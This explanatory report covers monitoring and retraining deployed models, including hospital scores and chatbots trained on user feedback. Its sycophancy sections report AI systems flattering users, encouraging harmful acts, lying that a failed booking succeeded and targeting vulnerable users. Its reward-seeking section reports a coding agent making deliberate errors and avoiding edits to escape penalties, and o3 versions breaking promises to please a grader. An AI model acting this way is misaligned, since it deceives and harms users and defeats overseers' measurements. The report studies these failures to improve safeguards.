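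Other designs have different tradeoffs. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) compares six procedures in simulations and stresses that the choice of procedure affects how quickly a monitor detects a decline, which assumptions it requires and how easy its results are to interpret.

### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding some alerts at random. If it hides 100 of the 1,000 alerts in the example, about 40 of those patients will deteriorate, which gives the true positive predictive value of 40%. Comparing this with the 20% rate among patients whose alerts doctors saw also shows how much the alerts help. But treatment would have prevented about 20 of those 40 cases, and the estimate still has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. To halve that margin, the hospital would have to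 hide 400 alerts, which would lead to about 80 preventable cases.

Retraining requires a hold-out set, a random group of patients, high-risk or not, for whom doctors see no score at all. The hospital trains the next version only on them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate how large the group should be. If N is the number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost of a patient without a score and k₂(n) the average cost of a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n patients, the total cost is

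k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

A larger hold-out set improves the next model but leaves more people without a score. Suppose the average harm per patient, in whatever units the hospital uses, is 10 without a score (k₁) and 6 + 400/n with a score from a model trained on n held-out patients (k₂(n)). The best hold-out size is then about 3,200 out of 100,000 patients (3.2%), or about 32,000 out of ten million (0.3%). A national score such as SPARRA could therefore use a hold-out set with a much smaller share of patients than a single hospital would need.

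The obvious objection to hold-out sets is that doctors would withhold useful information from some patients to benefit others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, take this objection seriously, although they think hold-out sets are generally necessary. A trial normally requires real uncertainty about which option is better, but that uncertainty is gone once a score has proved useful, and there is little reason to use a score that hasn't. Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals at random gives patients in the same hospital the same care but creates differences between regions.

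Their answer depends on how much harm a missing score could do. They consider a hold-out set defensible for SPARRA, because the admission that the score predicts may be months away and the score is a small part of a doctor's decision. They call a hold-out set for Epic's sepsis model a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are already very ill and a missed alert could kill them.

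Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer the general objection to holding patients out by arguing that holding no one out also harms patients, because the score then becomes inaccurate for the whole population. This argument is persuasive for SPARRA. For sepsis, the case against withholding assumes that the alerts help, which a high sensitivity or AUROC can't establish. Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts for every patient at once, so it had no comparison group to show whether patients were better or worse off. Chislett and colleagues note that there can be real uncertainty about a score's benefit when a hospital first introduces it. A random comparison is therefore easiest to justify at launch, but the outcomes collected then will be out of date when the model needs retraining years later.

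## Why can training on user approval make a system worse?

Companies that run chatbots can use user ratings to train a model as well as to monitor it. Training on ratings makes well-liked replies more common, which often improves the model, because people tend to like correct and useful answers. But people also like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them even when they are mistaken. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

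### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each shapes how the model behaves.

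The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT used memory and user feedback. One of them was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and does not say how much each change contributed. The incident is therefore good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it does not isolate their effect.

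Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behaviour of users given the new version with those of other users. The few people who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

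The rollout started on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users. When one person told ChatGPT they had stopped medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

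By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Three months later, according to Georgetown Law, the company had not published technical details of its fixes, so outsiders could not check them.

### How the weight on ratings changes the answer

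A reward with two parts, quality and agreeableness, is enough to produce this problem. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. Let q be the quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, as an expert would judge it. Let a be its agreeableness, measured by the chance that the user gives it a thumbs-up, and let w be the weight on ratings. Then

reward = (1 − w) × q + w × a

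| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reward if ratings have 20% of the weight | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Reward if ratings have 60% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The flattering answer wins once ratings have more than half of the weight. If the candid answer were only slightly better, with a quality of 0.55, the flattering one would win at any weight above about 14%. Raising the weight therefore changes the result first where the two answers are close in quality. Adding a signal based on ratings and weakening the primary signal both increase w, so OpenAI's explanation is consistent with this calculation.

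Now suppose 10% of conversations are like this one. In the other 90%, answers have a quality of 0.80 and get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, whatever the weight. When the company raises the weight from 20% to 60%, overall approval rises from 78% to 81%, but average quality falls from 0.80 to 0.77.

This would look like an improvement in an A/B test based on ratings, and also in a monitor that compares approval with its baseline after launch. More ratings would only make the apparent improvement more certain. Sorting them by topic would be even more misleading, because advice on business plans, which got much worse, would look like the greatest success, with approval up from 60% to 90%. To see the harm, the company needs a measure that it did not train on, such as experts' scores for a random sample of answers.

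### Training on simulated users

Researchers had produced more extreme versions of this problem before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process. They did this in four settings:

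- Therapy: users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Bookings: the booking software returned an error that users could not see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
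- Politics: users revealed their opinions through their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement and had the rest rate it poorly. The chatbot learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups because each conversation began with background about the user, such as signs of being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

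A small random audit could easily miss harm that affects so few people. The harm also did not show up on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

Two obvious remedies did not solve the problem. Adding safety data, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only a little but improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from lying. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

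Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, so the study is better evidence of what training on ratings can produce than of how often it happens. The result for the 2% is the most worrying because it requires only a few users who reward harmful answers. A product with a memory of past conversations could also provide the kind of background that the chatbot used to identify those users.

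### When agreement earns a higher reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences increases a chatbot's agreement with false beliefs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses a second model, called a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. Training then shifts the chatbot toward answers with a high predicted reward. In the idealised version, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

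Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 40% if β is 1 and to 65% if β is 2. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share would rise to 2.7% at β = 1, so a model that rarely agrees with a false belief is fairly well protected.

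Weak training depends on the average reward for each kind of answer, but strong training depends more on the highest rewards. Suppose every answer that corrects the user earns 1 point, while 95% of answers that agree with the user earn nothing and 5% earn 4 points. If 20% of answers agree with the user before training, that share falls to 18% at a training strength of β = 0.2 but rises to 25% at β = 1. A developer who tested only weak training would conclude that training reduced sycophancy.

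The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As the researchers generated more candidate answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Preference training can evidently make a system either more or less likely to agree with users' mistakes, and its overall effect depends on what people ask.

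Shapira and colleagues suggest reducing the reward for agreeing answers just enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. They did not test this remedy, which needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. Chatbot users who give thumbs-up ratings are normally judging answers to their own prompts, so if the conjecture is right, their ratings would be a worse training signal than the choices of independent annotators. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

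Sycophancy can also come from sources other than user approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models, from the base model, which has learned only to predict text, to the finished chatbot. A wrong claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", already shifted the answers of every base model. Claims attributed to a professor shifted them more than claims attributed to an unreliable source.

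Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training abandoned them more often. This included versions that had only been trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Removing ratings from the training would therefore not fully remove sycophancy, although the models were fairly small and the tests used only multiple-choice questions.

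### What real feedback contains

Because ratings are scarce, developers also look for feedback in what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from the WildChat collection of real conversations. About 82% of the users' next messages contained no explicit feedback, and 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, leaving only about 1% for praise. Some users complained when the model correctly refused a sensitive request, and a model trained on such complaints would learn to refuse less often.

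The purpose of a conversation matters too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot for everyday tasks, with LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users came to compare models. LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are shorter and include more unusual or poorly defined tasks. Someone testing a chatbot with a trick question may reward a different answer from someone who needs help with a job application.

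### Live tests at Meta

The clearest measurements of the trade-off between approval and quality come from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, keeping the reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) the same and varying the weight for Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

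| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on the choices of expert annotators. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the version with the highest weight on Love sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

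According to the paper's introduction, this kind of training raised Love reactions by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but that is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. The gain was also small in absolute terms, from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, or about 280 more Love reactions per million.

The reward model predicted ratings very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. Han and colleagues suggest using it to help decide which versions to release, together with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Those checks are essential because the score alone would have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye.

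*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta compared eight new versions with their predecessors in week-long A/B tests, and seven increased engagement. The exception, version 12, lowered use per active user by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. The training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model instead of making the chatbot more engaging.

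Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign. That limit is based largely on one failure, so other companies should not copy the number. A sounder lesson is to keep the measure of success separate from the training reward, since the A/B test exposed a problem that looked like progress on the reward model's main score. But engagement has the same weakness as ratings, because a chatbot that flatters people may also keep them talking longer.

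Nie and colleagues also tried models that predict thumbs-up reactions and concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often skipped the button after a useful clarifying question and pressed it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. Training on these reactions would therefore have favoured long answers and flattery. Meta uses the predictions only to help choose examples for the model to imitate. The team's conclusion is strong testimony because its stated goal was to increase engagement.

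### Following the grader

Automated graders can cause a similar problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to measure whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its users and developers. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

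| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points earlier in training and 78 points late in training. The researchers limit their claims to the coding and alignment tasks they tested. The study also did not involve user ratings, so it provides little evidence about how often chatbots flatter people. But it suggests that longer training can make a model more sensitive to whatever its grader rewards, which makes a poor choice of reward more harmful.

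### The case for learning from users

Developers keep using this feedback because it reveals problems that their own tests miss. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong, though it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Failures in real conversations showed Meta that its social chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English. The team collected more training examples of this kind and corrected the reward model's preference for English, which cut the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%. Annotators following a company's guidelines may also care about different things than users do.

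The code editor Cursor goes further and trains continuously on its users' behaviour. Its Tab model suggests code as people type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

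The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This reward works better than a heart reaction to a chatbot's reply partly because it also penalizes bothering the user.

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in A/B tests the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent tried to use a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors on tasks where it was likely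 to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these errors as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward.

As safeguards, the company monitors such behaviour, runs coding tests on each new version before release, and trains almost entirely on data from the current version. It also argues that cheating is more likely to be caught in real use than in simulated training, because users who need working code will notice. It says that if the reward accurately reflects what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

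That condition is the weak point of the argument, since Composer's deliberate errors raised its reward without helping anyone. Code is still a relatively favourable case, because a programmer has to run it and deal with the result, whereas someone told that a business plan is brilliant may not learn otherwise for a year. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that nobody notices until the following month would still have counted as a success.

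## What checks should stand between feedback and retraining?

Retraining is the right response to only some alarms. Before retraining a system on new data, a team needs to know why performance changed and whether the data can be trusted.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model starts to predict many more cases than occur. At least five explanations are possible, and each calls for a different response.

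| What happened | How the hospital could tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A failed connection turns missing blood pressure readings into zeros, which look like dangerously low pressure | Zeros appear in the records from one day to the next | Repair the connection |
| Sepsis becomes less common in summer (label shift) | There are fewer septic patients, but they look the same as before | Recalibrate |
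| A new drug lowers blood pressure in patients without sepsis (concept shift) | The extra false alerts are mostly for patients on the drug | Retrain, with the drug as an input |
| The rule that counts sepsis cases looks for diagnosis codes that doctors no longer use | Doctors' notes describe sepsis in patients whom the rule leaves out | Rewrite the rule and count again |
| Doctors act on the alerts and prevent some cases | Patients whose alerts the hospital withheld at random still develop sepsis at the predicted rate | Leave the model alone |

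It makes sense to check the connection and the counting rule first, because both checks are quick and the data are unfit for recalibration or retraining if either fails.

A hospital may also lack the right to change the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that licences for commercial models may forbid local recalibration or retraining. The hospital can then fix problems in its own data, but for any other problem it has to switch the model off or wait for the vendor.

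### How retraining can preserve a fault

Suppose the model has only one input, whether a patient's blood pressure is low. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Blood pressure is low in 40 of them and in 95 of the others, so the model gives patients with low pressure a 30% risk and everyone else a 1.2% risk. Then the connection fails, and a random 10% of patients get a reading of zero. About 222 patients now register as having low pressure instead of 135, and the model predicts 75 cases instead of 50.

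Retraining would stop the alarm. Only 41 of those 222 patients have sepsis, so the new model would learn that low pressure means an 18.5% risk, and its predictions would again add up to 50 cases. But if the hospital's threshold for alerts is a 20% risk, the new model would never trigger one. Repairing the connection wouldn't help, because the model would still give patients whose pressure really is low a risk of 18.5% instead of 30%.

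In summer, almost the same adjustment would be correct. Under label shift, recalibration multiplies each patient's odds of sepsis by the change in the overall odds:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds)

For a patient with low pressure, the old odds of sepsis are 40 to 95, or 0.42. If sepsis becomes half as common, the overall odds fall from 50/950 to 25/975, a factor of 0.49. Multiplying the patient's old odds by that factor gives 0.205, or a risk of 17%. That risk is correct in summer. The model that gives 18.5% after the connection fails is wrong, but it would also look well calibrated on recent data. The hospital can tell the two cases apart only by finding out what happened to the readings.

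### Checking the labels

A team should check labels before training on them, and it helps to know where each one came from. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance system for medical AI that stores the source, collection period, labelling method, reviewers and timestamps of every batch of data. To guard against feedback loops, a team should also record whether the person who labelled a case had seen the model's prediction, and whether the prediction changed what happened next. Otherwise, a photo tag that someone typed may look identical in a database to one that someone accepted from a model. These records let a team find and remove all the labels from a faulty source, though they don't correct wrong labels.

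Random audits can find wrong labels whatever their source. If 2% of labels are wrong, an audit of 200 labels has a 98% chance of finding at least one error, but small audits miss rare label errors as easily as they miss rare rule violations. Auditors may also make the same mistakes they are checking for, especially if they see the model's answer first.

Another safeguard is to require a minimum share of labels from people who work independently of the model. In the simplified version of Taori and Hashimoto's feedback loop, bias settles at the amount each round of training adds, divided by the human share of labels. If each round adds two percentage points and the developer wants a bias of no more than five, people must supply at least 40% of the labels. But if people merely accept the model's suggestions for half of those labels, the independent share is only 20% and the bias can reach ten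 points.

### Using and renewing a reference set

Developers can test the new model on a reference set of cases that have trusted outcomes and that the deployed system has neither influenced nor been trained on. The model that learned from false blood pressure readings would fail this test, because on the original 1,000 patients it would predict 35 cases instead of 50 and issue no alerts.

However, the set can't test for anything missing from its cases, such as a new disease or a new kind of request to a chatbot. It can also make a good update look worse. Once the new blood pressure drug is common, a model that has correctly learned to give low blood pressure less weight may do worse on patients from before the drug existed. The hospital therefore needs a second set of recent cases with trusted outcomes. If the new model does worse on the old set but better on the recent one, conditions have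 probably changed and the update may be sound. If it does worse on both, something went wrong in training.

A reference set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if no one trains on it. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 cases and releases the one with the best score. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 82.4% by luck. Versions of the same model tend to make the same errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

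The team can renew the set by replacing a quarter of it every three months with a random sample of recent cases, labelled by experts who haven't seen the model's predictions. Before each switch, the team should score the current model on both the old and the new set, so that it doesn't mistake a harder set for a worse model. The original set is worth keeping for long-term comparisons. Treatment affects the outcomes of new cases, and careful labelling can't remove that effect, so the hospital also needs to withhold some alerts or estimate the effect.

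The baseline for comparison matters as much as the cases. Afdideh and colleagues also tested their system on software that outlines brain tumours in scans. The software is scored on how well its outlines overlap with those of experts, with 1 being a perfect match. One approved version scored 0.742, and the next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. The system allowed no decline from the last approved version, so it rejected all five. With a tolerance slightly above 0.019, it would have approved the first of them, adopted its score as the new baseline and then approved the other four. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in total, even though each decline was within the tolerance. A limit on the total decline from a fixed baseline would prevent this.

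### From side-by-side running to full release

After these tests, a team can run the new model alongside the old one on live cases while people see only the old one's output. For yes-or-no predictions, the team needs to check only the cases on which the two models disagree. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 10,000 patients, and experts find that the new model is right on 180 and the old one on 120. The new model makes 60 fewer errors overall, because the two models make the same errors on the other 9,700 patients.

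Running the old and new models side by side is a good way to expose missing inputs and other differences between test data and live data. It can't expose errors that both models make, or show how people will react to the new one. The outcomes may also be biased toward the new model. If a warning from the old model leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the new model is counted as correct if it gave no warning.

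Afdideh and colleagues suggest keeping several older versions running in the background and treating a sudden rise in disagreement, especially within one group of patients, as a possible sign of corrupted data. The idea is sensible, but they haven't tested it, and a good update would also increase disagreement.

Limits for separate groups can stop a release that improves the average at one group's expense. They work only if the team has defined the group, the group has enough cases, and the limits are strict enough to catch disparities that matter. In the sepsis test of AEGIS, sensitivity differed by as much as 12 percentage points between age groups or sexes. The researchers call such disparities small, and none breached a limit. But a hospital where the model found 75% of cases in one group and 63% in another would have good reason to investigate.

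Gradual release limits the harm from whatever the earlier checks missed. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and a new version gives harmful advice in one conversation in 1,000. A full release would lead to about 700 harmful conversations in a week, while a release to 1% of users would lead to about seven. If the harm occurs in only one conversation in 10,000, the small release has about a 50% chance of producing no examples that week. The usefulness of gradual release also depends on what the company measures. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group first, and those users seemed to like it.

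Rollback means restoring the previous version, so a team has to keep that version along with its instructions, settings and data pipeline. Anthropic's incidents showed that a fault can lie in the software around an unchanged model, in which case restoring only the model does not help. Rollback also does not remove the data that the faulty version influenced, so the next retraining may bring part of the fault back unless the team has recorded which version was in use for each case.

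### Scheduled, alarm-triggered or continuous?

Retraining on a schedule is the simplest policy. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) cites QRISK, a score for the risk of a heart attack or stroke that is revised every year, and EuroSCORE, a score for heart surgery that went twelve years without an update. Scheduled retraining can correct slow changes that are too small to set off an alarm. But it may come months after a sudden change, or fall in a week when a connection is broken.

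Levy and colleagues tested alarm-triggered updating on 34,912 COVID-19 patients at a group of New York hospitals. They built models to predict 28-day survival, then tracked the models through later waves of the pandemic. They moved a window of 2,000 patients forward 500 at a time and updated a model whenever its predicted probabilities differed from observed survival by more than three percentage points on average. The table shows the results for their main model on 25,677 later patients.

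| Type of update | Average calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 0.758 |
| Shift all the predictions up or down together | 2.1 points | 0.753 |
| Shift the predictions and adjust their spread | 1.6 points | 0.755 |
| Re-estimate the whole model | 1.4 points | 0.749 |

The simplest correction removed more than 80% of the calibration error. Survival had risen from 77% in the earlier patients to 89% in the later ones, so the model mainly needed to predict higher survival. Re-estimating the whole model added little and made it slightly worse at ranking patients. For a more complex model built from decision trees, re-estimation lowered AUROC from 0.762 to 0.749 and left it no better calibrated than the simplest correction did, probably because 2,000 patients are too few to rebuild such a model well.

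For another model, the researchers compared recalibrating after an alarm with updating at every step. Calibration error was 1.5 points with the alarm and 2.4 with constant updating, while AUROC was practically the same. This suggests that more frequent updating doesn't necessarily improve predictions, but the two methods also changed the model in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

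There is less evidence on cost. Much of the cost comes from checking new versions. Suppose experts spend five minutes on each of 2,000 cases before every release, or about 167 hours. With monthly retraining, these checks would take 2,000 hours a year. A team that instead checked 145 random cases a week and retrained three times a year, each time after an alarm, would need about 630 hours a year for monitoring and 500 for releases. A team that retrained monthly would still need some monitoring to notice failures between releases.

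Continuous retraining leaves no time for such checks, so the code editor Cursor depends on automated tests and on users who notice quickly when code fails. A hospital that waits days or weeks for a diagnosis doesn't get feedback that quickly. For most medical models, the best starting point is probably to recalibrate after a confirmed alarm, retrain only if that isn't enough, and schedule a review at least once a year to catch changes that no alarm detects.

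### AEGIS and eleven sepsis assessments

AEGIS combines several of these safeguards into fixed rules. Afdideh and colleagues tested it on public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, plus patients from a second. They set aside 4,067 patients from the first hospital as a reference set and trained a sepsis model on 8,134 others. They then added new batches of patients and retrained the model ten times. At each assessment, the system went through these rules in order:

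1. Reject the new model if its sensitivity is below 65% or another safety measure is below its minimum.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 percentage points below the first model's 72.3%.
3. Approve it with closer monitoring if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted significantly.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

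A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use performs badly on the newest patients or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inputs shifted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial training data | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0% | Approve |
| 1 to 5 | More patients from the same hospital | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | 0% | Approve |
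| 6 | Patients from the second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 41% | Approve with closer monitoring |
| 7 | Clean data, added to a mix from both hospitals | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme distortions | 69.7% | 95.6% | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean data | 82.4% | 85.6% | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted inputs and outcomes | 42.8% | 99.9% | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

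Assessment 10 is strong evidence for using a reference set. Corrupted records made up 51% of the training data, and the new model missed more than half of the septic patients. Its AUROC was still 0.91, down from 0.92 at the start but above the minimum of 0.70, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have approved it.

In the test, AEGIS rejected the model but still added the corrupted batch to the training data. It added every batch regardless of its decision, although its design calls for testing and expert review first. If the next batch had contained 3,000 clean patients, 48% of the training data would still have been corrupted. A hospital should keep a suspicious batch out of the training data until someone has explained it.

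The decision at assessment 8 is harder to defend. The new model's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the first model's, which should have led to clinical review under the second rule. The model at assessment 7 did go to review, even though it was slightly better. According to the researchers' comparison of simpler versions of the system, the full version defers this check when the alarm goes off. They argue that danger to the model in use makes a replacement more urgent. But strange data are a reason for more human review, and this rule reduced it. The last fully approved model had a sensitivity of 75.3% on the same reference set, so the replacement would have missed about six more of every 100 septic patients than that model.

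The decision at assessment 7 was close to chance. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reference patients, they got the same decision only 59% of the time. AEGIS can calculate this figure, but the test did not use it in any decision. Requiring a minimum level of confidence before approval would be an easy improvement.

Afdideh and colleagues designed most of the later batches to trigger particular decisions, so the test mainly shows that the rules work as written. They also ran a more realistic test of drift detection, using unaltered patient data from the second hospital. With the 30% limit, AEGIS detected the difference in none of the batches of 100 patients, 11% of the batches of 200 and all of the batches of 500, though a small hospital could wait a long time for 500 patients. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the first hospital.

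AEGIS measures shifts in inputs and does not directly detect concept shift. It relies on experts having labelled the new cases correctly, and its thresholds are illustrative. The sepsis model used data from each patient's entire stay, including the period after sepsis began, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict sepsis early. AEGIS is a useful template for deciding in advance who or what can block an update, but a hospital would have to set and justify its own limits.

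### The law in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. Developers must design these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops. The article sets no numerical limit or minimum share of human labels. It is also unclear how far the article covers a model that stays fixed between occasional retrainings.

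Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. An amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027.

The same amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that define a high-risk system also start later, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet.

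The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. If retraining counted as a significant change, a company could avoid the new duties by leaving an outdated model alone. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission may limit requirements, including those in Article 15, where product law gives equivalent protection.

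An amendment now allows companies, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. This makes checks for separate groups easier. The amendment specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

In the United States, a device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each listed change without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining every three months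 as long as sensitivity on a reference set stays above 72%. It would not cover using the same model to predict a different disease.

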